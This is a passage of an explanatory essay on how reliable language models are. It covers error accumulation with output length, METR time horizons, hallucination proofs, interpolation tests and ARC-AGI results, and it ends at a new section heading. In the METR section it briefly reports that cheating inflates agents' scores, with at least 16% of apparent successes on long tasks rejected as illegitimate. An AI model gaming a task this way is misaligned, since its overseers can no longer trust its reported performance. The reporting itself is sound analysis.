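Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls as outputs get longer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi. A constant error rate per output token did not fit the results well. They propose that at each step the model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but also gives a little weight to many irrelevant ones. On this account, the resulting errors add up in the model's internal vectors, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold.

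To turn this into a formula they assume that the model behaves like a perfect one with slightly wrong weights, that the largest error in each output follows a bell curve, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the task's length c. Accuracy then depends on two fitted numbers: a noise rate, written here as ν, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. The general formula uses the incomplete gamma function, but for q = 2 it reduces to

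accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (ν c²))

With ν = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Compared with a constant error rate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so a model can look perfect in short tests and fail in somewhat longer ones.

The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow one prescribed method, the formula fitted, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods. The fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a version of the formula in which errors grow only with the square root of the length fitted about as well.

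In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses once the puzzle passes a certain size, and suggested that reasoning itself breaks down. Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, and accuracy collapsed in the same way. Accumulated small errors are therefore enough to explain the collapse. Raju and Netrapalli also reduced these errors without changing the network. When prompted to write each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro did with a plain prompt. They also note that choosing a definite token at each step removes small errors in the vectors. Looped networks, which reason in vectors alone, lose this protection.

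A more general claim comes from Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the output Y, and I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input X resolves. For arithmetic, or a program with a complete specification, the ceiling is 1 if every output that meets the requirements counts as correct. A vague specification lowers the ceiling until someone supplies the missing details. For a poem, more details can raise the ceiling but not all the way to 1, because readers disagree about what is good. The ceiling applies to every architecture, so it is not a reason to replace the transformer.

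Majumdar also concludes that if each step departs from the target with probability ε, an output of L steps fails with probability at least 1 − exp(−εL), so the minimum failure rate rises with length. This is nearly LeCun's formula, and it needs his assumption that an output does not recover after a departure. The result as stated also assumes that the error rate is *at most* ε, but a minimum failure rate requires it to be *at least* ε. As evidence, Majumdar notes that top scores level off well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks but are nearly perfect on saturated mathematics benchmarks. These scores are consistent with the idea of ceilings, but they don't test whether performance declines with length.

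### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

Reversing lists is a poor guide to useful work, and models can write code for it anyway. The best-known measurements on more realistic tasks come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

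P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success declines as t increases, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which success is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's time horizon at 50% success rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached about 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's horizon at 80% success at about four hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had not published both figures for a newer leading model by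 October, and the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In January METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. Cheating also inflates the results. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of that length as illegitimate. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

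*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

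Some critics doubt the scale itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calculates that the original study had about three successful human attempts per task in its main collection, mostly by people from METR's professional network. He also objects that hourly pay rewarded slowness, although there were also bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in the full collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for models as their length rises from two minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

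The larger gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work, which has vaguer goals and depends more on context. Naam calculates from the companies' own figures that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and broken tools. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

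### Whether failure comes at a constant rate

METR's numbers allow a test of LeCun's argument at the scale of whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and the horizon at any other success rate p is

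T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

A 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate implies a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Measured 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than this. Mythos Preview's is four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, also about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. In the original METR paper, the ratios were between a quarter and a sixth. If METR's curve held up to 99%, those ratios would imply a 99% horizon of roughly three to ten minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort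 the result. The choice of curve matters less closer to 50%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, found that models ranked in much the same order under Ord's curve and METR's.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that agents do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so agents would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks.

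One explanation is that agents fail less often per hour once they are well into a task, perhaps because they have understood it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot establish this, although Ord now thinks that failure rates decline. Suppose agents have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The failure rate on each kind of task stays constant, but the combined rate between the eighth and sixteenth hours is only a fifth of the rate between the first and second, because few of the harder tasks are still going well by then. OpenAI's tasks differ this much, with agents succeeding at 79% of those that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models.

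Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, two successes at the one-hour task are less likely than one at the two-hour task. Zhao found that they were more likely for the five leading models in METR's original data, which counts against both a constant and a falling rate. On the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The comparison also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, and the pattern Zhao found could arise because human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty.

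The repeated attempts show more clearly that failures are not mostly bad luck. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that across METR's data, all attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Random slips that accumulate with length would produce mixed results far more often. Much of the difficulty comes from particular things a model cannot do, which the argument about compounding errors does not explain.

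### What a 50% success rate leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that reliability has always been the main problem with these models, and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. When some commentators said after the Mythos result that the model had outgrown METR's tasks, he answered that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95% success. He also attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters and other symbolic tools around the models.

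METR's main reason for using a 50% success rate is that it is the easiest to estimate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, so horizons at higher success rates seem to follow the same trend with a delay. Under Ord's model, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings of the 50% horizon, or a little over two years at the recent pace. That forecast assumes the trend will continue and relies on a 99% horizon that nobody has measured.

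A second reply is that failures matter little when a checker can catch them. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 always failed a third of the two-hour tasks, and no number of further attempts would have solved them. This correlation helps the models when every attempt must succeed. Zhao cites a calculation that the horizon at which four attempts all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single attempt, whereas a single constant failure rate for every task would make it four times shorter.

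Marcus is right about work that nobody checks, where a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is almost useless. His objection does not show that a different architecture would be more reliable. If tools and checkers account for much of the gain, they have made systems built on language models more reliable without replacing the network.

### Proofs that some false statements are unavoidable

Checking can remove an error only if the checker has the right answer. Two mathematical results seem to show that language models must sometimes state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinating. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published the broader one in 2024. They treat a model as any computable procedure that answers every question, and truth as a function that assigns each question one correct answer. They number all the models and the questions, then define the correct answer to question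 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a longer version of the construction makes each one wrong infinitely often.

The proof covers any computable system, including whatever might replace language models. It defines the correct answers so that the models get some wrong, so it does not show that they must fail on questions people actually ask. Majumdar says such results establish that failures exist, but not how many to expect.

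Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues gave a more practical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare producing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones, and prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − small corrections

The corrections are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it penalises misplaced confidence.

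For example, nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. A standard statistical result is that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the share of new questions about facts that do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model that answers every such question should be wrong at least 20% of the time, apart from the corrections. More data reduces these errors only if it contains the missing birthdays.

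A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed table, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. Xu's theorem still applies in the sense that the program cannot answer every question correctly, but it declines those questions instead of answering them wrongly. Models guess anyway partly because most benchmarks give no credit for declining. A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, and the same guess loses six points on average.

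Abstaining prevents only some errors because the model has to detect which of its answers are uncertain. If its training data repeat a false birthday often enough, it will give that date with confidence, and rechecking its reasoning is unlikely to correct the mistake.

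## How models handle problems unlike their training data

Some critics think language models do little more than recall their training data. On their view, a model answers a new question by blending the answers to similar questions from its training, which researchers call interpolation. Such a system could seem very capable because most of what people ask resembles something already written down, but it could still be unable to work out a rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case.

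Interpolation literally means estimating a value between known ones, such as the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that once data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones. Language models work with thousands of dimensions, so the claim that they interpolate must mean, more loosely, that their answers depend on similarity to training examples. If that is true, accuracy should fall as problems become less like those examples, even when they are no harder for someone who knows the rule.

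### Ciphers, kiwis and river crossings

In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-4 with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "eggs" into "rttf", and a shift of two turns it into "giiu". Internet users have long hidden jokes and spoilers with the shift of 13, so it is far more common in training data, and GPT-4 decoded it much more reliably. GPT-4 also did better when the message was a likely English sentence, decoding 51% of those but only 13% of unlikely ones, although the procedure is the same for both.

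When McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1 a year later, the model decoded 92% of the likely sentences and 47% of the unlikely ones. Its largest gains over earlier models were on rare variants of common tasks. Familiarity still helped, but recall is a poor explanation for the 47%, since the group had chosen those sentences to be improbable. People also read bad handwriting better when the sentence makes sense, even though they can read individual letters.

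For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular school mathematics test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o's fell from 95.2% to 94.9%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy much more, by 17.5 to 65.7 points across models. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a habit of using every number works well on them. That habit looks very much like the pattern matching that the critics describe. But the most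 capable model, o1-preview, had the smallest drop. As far as is publicly known, all the models were transformers, so the difference between them probably comes from size and training.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues reported the collapse on large Towers of Hanoi, also covered three other puzzles, including a river crossing in which pairs of people share a small boat. The researchers compared models that reason at length with versions of the same models that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit.

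The comparison between puzzles is the result most relevant to interpolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river crossings. If so, the model's success depended more on how familiar the puzzle was than on how many moves it took.

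Alex Lawsen replied within days, naming Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that some answers were too long for the models, which could write at most 64,000 tokens. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and at roughly ten tokens per move the answer would run to more than 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

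The point about impossible crossings is correct. The point about output limits applies only to the largest towers, because a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens and the models failed at around ten discs or fewer. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles later in 2025. Models still failed at about eight discs when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones. This makes a shortage of examples a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't explain why models failed with three pairs. The accumulation of small errors that Raju and Netrapalli measured is enough to explain the tower failures. All of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

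### A rule with one entry missing

Tests on large models are limited because nobody can search trillions of training tokens for everything that resembles a given problem. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on an artificial task in which similar examples point to the wrong answer.

The task is to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. At each step a cell looks at itself and its two neighbours, and becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Logicians call this operation XOR. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, so the whole rule fits in a small table:

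| Left, centre, right | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gray hid one entry, for example the last, by never scoring the network's prediction at places where 111 occurs. Now suppose a system guesses the missing entry by similarity. The three patterns that differ from 111 in one cell all give 0. Three more differ in two cells and give 1, and 000 differs in all three and gives 0. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights that the system gives to patterns at each distance, the votes are

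for 0: 3w₁ + w₃  for 1: 3w₂

The method never gives a closer pattern less weight than a more distant one, so it predicts 0, but the right answer is 1. Its prediction is wrong whichever entry is missing. Gray proved that a range of standard similarity methods must fail in this way.

The network has another source of evidence because it predicts four steps in a row. If it gets 111 wrong at the first step, the wrong value becomes part of its neighbours' patterns at the second, where the training software does score some predictions. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps of data determine the missing entry but one step does not.

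In the first runs, only 8 of 80 networks had found the missing entry after 50 passes through the training data. When Gray trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 succeeded. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got under 1% of the hidden cases right when given the same inputs. Gray then analysed two networks with perfect scores and found that both computed XOR.

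In a further experiment, closer to ordinary language modelling, the network read numbers produced by a pair of operations, wrote out which operations they were, and applied the second one to a new number. It had trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs. It did better than every similarity method on the missing pair, and leaving out the written intermediate steps roughly halved its accuracy.

Gray concludes that transformers can in principle learn rules that are absent from their direct training signal, but leaves open when this happens in large-scale language training. Success depended heavily on how the networks were trained. On a related rule with a wider neighbourhood, all ten networks succeeded when their predictions were fed into the next step as probabilities, and none did when they predicted one step at a time. Ordinary pretraining supplies the true earlier text at every position, so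 a wrong guess does not carry over into the next prediction. The network also had indirect evidence for the missing entry, so it inferred something its data implied rather than inventing a rule from nothing. The strict version of the interpolation claim would rule out even that inference.

### Coloured grids

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests so that each puzzle has its own rule. Version 1 appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to change another grid in the same way. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), there are typically two to six examples, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colours. The following puzzle is an invented one in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

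```
Example 1       Example 2       Test

3 0 0   0 0 0   0 2 0   0 0 0   4 0 0
0 0 5 → 0 0 0   0 0 0 → 0 2 0   6 0 1 → ?
0 0 0   3 0 5   0 7 0   0 7 0   0 0 0
```

In the first example everything falls to the bottom, and in the second a falling square lands on another. The answer therefore has 4 on top of 6 in the left column and 1 at the bottom right. Version 2, from 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context.

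Every one of these puzzles can be solved by people without training, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of version 1 and together solved all of them. For version 2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

GPT-4o scored about 5% on version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2024, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2. Cheaper systems also improved. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% on version 2 at about $0.20 per puzzle, and a year later Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, won with 91.25%. It used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winner's announcement, *Österreichische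 KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

ARC Prize does not publish the test puzzles, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they may have trained on many similar puzzles. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model, given grids of numbers, used the test's colour code in its reasoning, although the code was not in the prompt. In Cognizant's experiment, a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public version 1 puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The same approach solved about 17% of version 2. A high score on version 1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, as Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence would suggest.

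### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no rules and no stated goal, and has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and carry the lesson into harder levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

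min(1, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline, h, scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, h was set at a demanding standard, the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play records that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

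Models initially scored close to zero. The table shows the main results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the web. The most recent scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
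| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns result from a dispute about harnesses. ARC Prize first tested every model with the same minimal harness, reasoning that a generally intelligent system should not need help from engineers who know the test. A trial with Duke University gave good evidence for this policy. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the intelligence behind the first score evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

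In July OpenAI objected that the minimal software was a handicap. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of discarding it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

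Chollet largely accepted the point. In his reply, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer can use are fair, as long as testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, and the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning.

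TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol wrongly mixes the two columns. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness. Memory evidently made more difference than long deliberation. But the adapter contains no information about the games, so it cannot have supplied their rules.

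ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost about $18,800, less than the roughly $26,100 for the 62.7% run. Divided across the 55 semi-private games mentioned in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that is about $340 and $475 per game. Human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Since the model begins each game without knowing its rules, the number of actions it takes is a reasonable measure of how much experience it needs to learn them. Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand on the objects in a game and how they interacted, then used these notes to plan, which is hard to describe as blending remembered answers.

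The results do not rule out heavy practice on similar games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, developers can build thousands more, and the leading companies do not disclose their training data. Some of the other scores seem to come from narrow practice. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 89% on version 1 and 57.5% on version 2 but only 0.4% on version 3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same three versions. Skill with coloured grids carried over poorly to the games, as the interpolation claim predicts, though GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that a lack of memory may explain part of the gap.

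### What Chollet now thinks

In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted Chollet's 2024 podcast remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years. The remark is a poor guide to his present position. After version 3 of the ARC-AGI test appeared, he said that any rapid rise in its scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months.

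In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in ability, but does not call Astra an AGI. The foundation says it warned at launch against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. This is a reasonable limit on what the test can establish, although it fits badly with Semafor's headline. The next version, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

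Marcus was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he took the model's symbolic notes as support for his long campaign for symbolic methods, and said the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Telling a rule from a dense memory

A sceptic can always suppose that a model succeeded because its training data contained something similar enough. One way to test this is to see what makes accuracy fall. Accuracy should fall on problems with few similar examples if the model relies on memory, and on problems with many steps if it applies a rule imperfectly. With ciphers, researchers can compare rare and common shifts on messages of the same length, then compare long and short messages. GPT-4's trouble with rare shifts fits reliance on memory, while the failures on tall towers look more like mistakes in applying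 a rule.

Problems are more informative when the closest examples mislead. The years 5296 and 5304 are leap years, but 5300 is not, because a century year has to be divisible by 400. A system that judged 5300 by those two years would get it wrong. A language model has probably read the leap-year rule, though, and only has to apply it, so Gray's missing entry is a purer case.

Researchers can also change one part of a problem and check whether only the corresponding part of the answer changes. In his experiment with pairs of operations, Gray replaced some of the numbers with ones that fitted a different operation. The network named the new operation in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operation. When he altered only the numbers that identified the first operation, the network still named the second correctly at least 94% of the time. A network that had only memorized whole problems would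 be unlikely to identify the two operations so independently.

The most direct evidence that models can learn rules that work beyond their training examples comes from examining their internal computations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, showing it 30% of the possible sums. It soon memorised those sums but got nearly all the others wrong. After much longer training it got the others right too. Nanda's group found that the network had learned to represent numbers as rotations and to add them by combining the rotations. When they removed the components that did this, its accuracy collapsed. The network had therefore moved from memorising answers to applying a rule without any change to its architecture.

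Large models can combine memorized facts with general procedures. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another retrieved the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. It also used the same stored fact in different settings, such as working out a year in a citation. People use memorized times tables in a similar way when they multiply 13 by 14 on paper.

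## Whether predicting text produces a model of the world

Arithmetic suits a network trained on text, because the numbers and the rules for adding them can both appear in writing. But most text is about things that writing can only describe, such as a cup falling off a table. Some critics conclude that a system trained on such text learns how words go together without learning anything about cups. Others argue that predicting text well enough requires a world model, an internal representation from which a system can work out how a situation will change.

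### The octopus, the parrot and the detective

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the critics' case in 2020, arguing that no learner can recover meaning from text alone, however much text there is. They defined meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text supplies only the expression, which they called form.

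In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

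The story's ending depends on how little the octopus has overheard. Language models have processed survival guides and hunting stories, and a 2026 model can give sensible advice about a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the model only passes on what people who knew about bears wrote down, and the story gives no way to tell whether it does more than that. They also limited their claim to learning from form alone, and allowed that text combined with images or other data might teach some meaning. Many leading models now take images as well as text, so the strict argument no longer covers them.

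In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Their paper is mostly about environmental harm and biased training data, and it relies on the earlier argument for its claim about meaning.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the next word reliably, a model has to work out who did it. The example shows that training rewards a network for modeling the events, but the network might still get most of its accuracy from simpler cues.

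*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that is not yet full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. The paper also proves that if a model identifies exactly the legal next moves in every position, it must have the rules right. Near-perfect accuracy on legal moves is little evidence that a model has learned the rules, so researchers have to examine the network or test it in unusual situations.

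### An Othello board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no picture of the board, no rules and no information about colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li's group trained another network without any game that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on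 those games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's internal vectors. A probe is a small, separate classifier, trained here to predict from those vectors whether a given square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

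A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li's group also tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They altered the internal vectors until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the remaining layers run. The network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the edit. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have been retrieving remembered positions.

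Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the original probes had to be fairly complicated in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network labels each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and once researchers look for those labels, the simplest kind of probe can read them. Adding a vector to the network's activations is enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the study with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

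The Othello networks learned the structure of a world from form alone. Bender and Koller could still say that nothing connects the internal grid to real discs, and that it could stand for anything with the same rules. Their point about reference stands, but giving useful advice mostly requires knowing the structure. A bigger reservation is that Othello is a tiny world in which a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas ordinary text leaves most things out and some of it is false.

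### Directions through Manhattan

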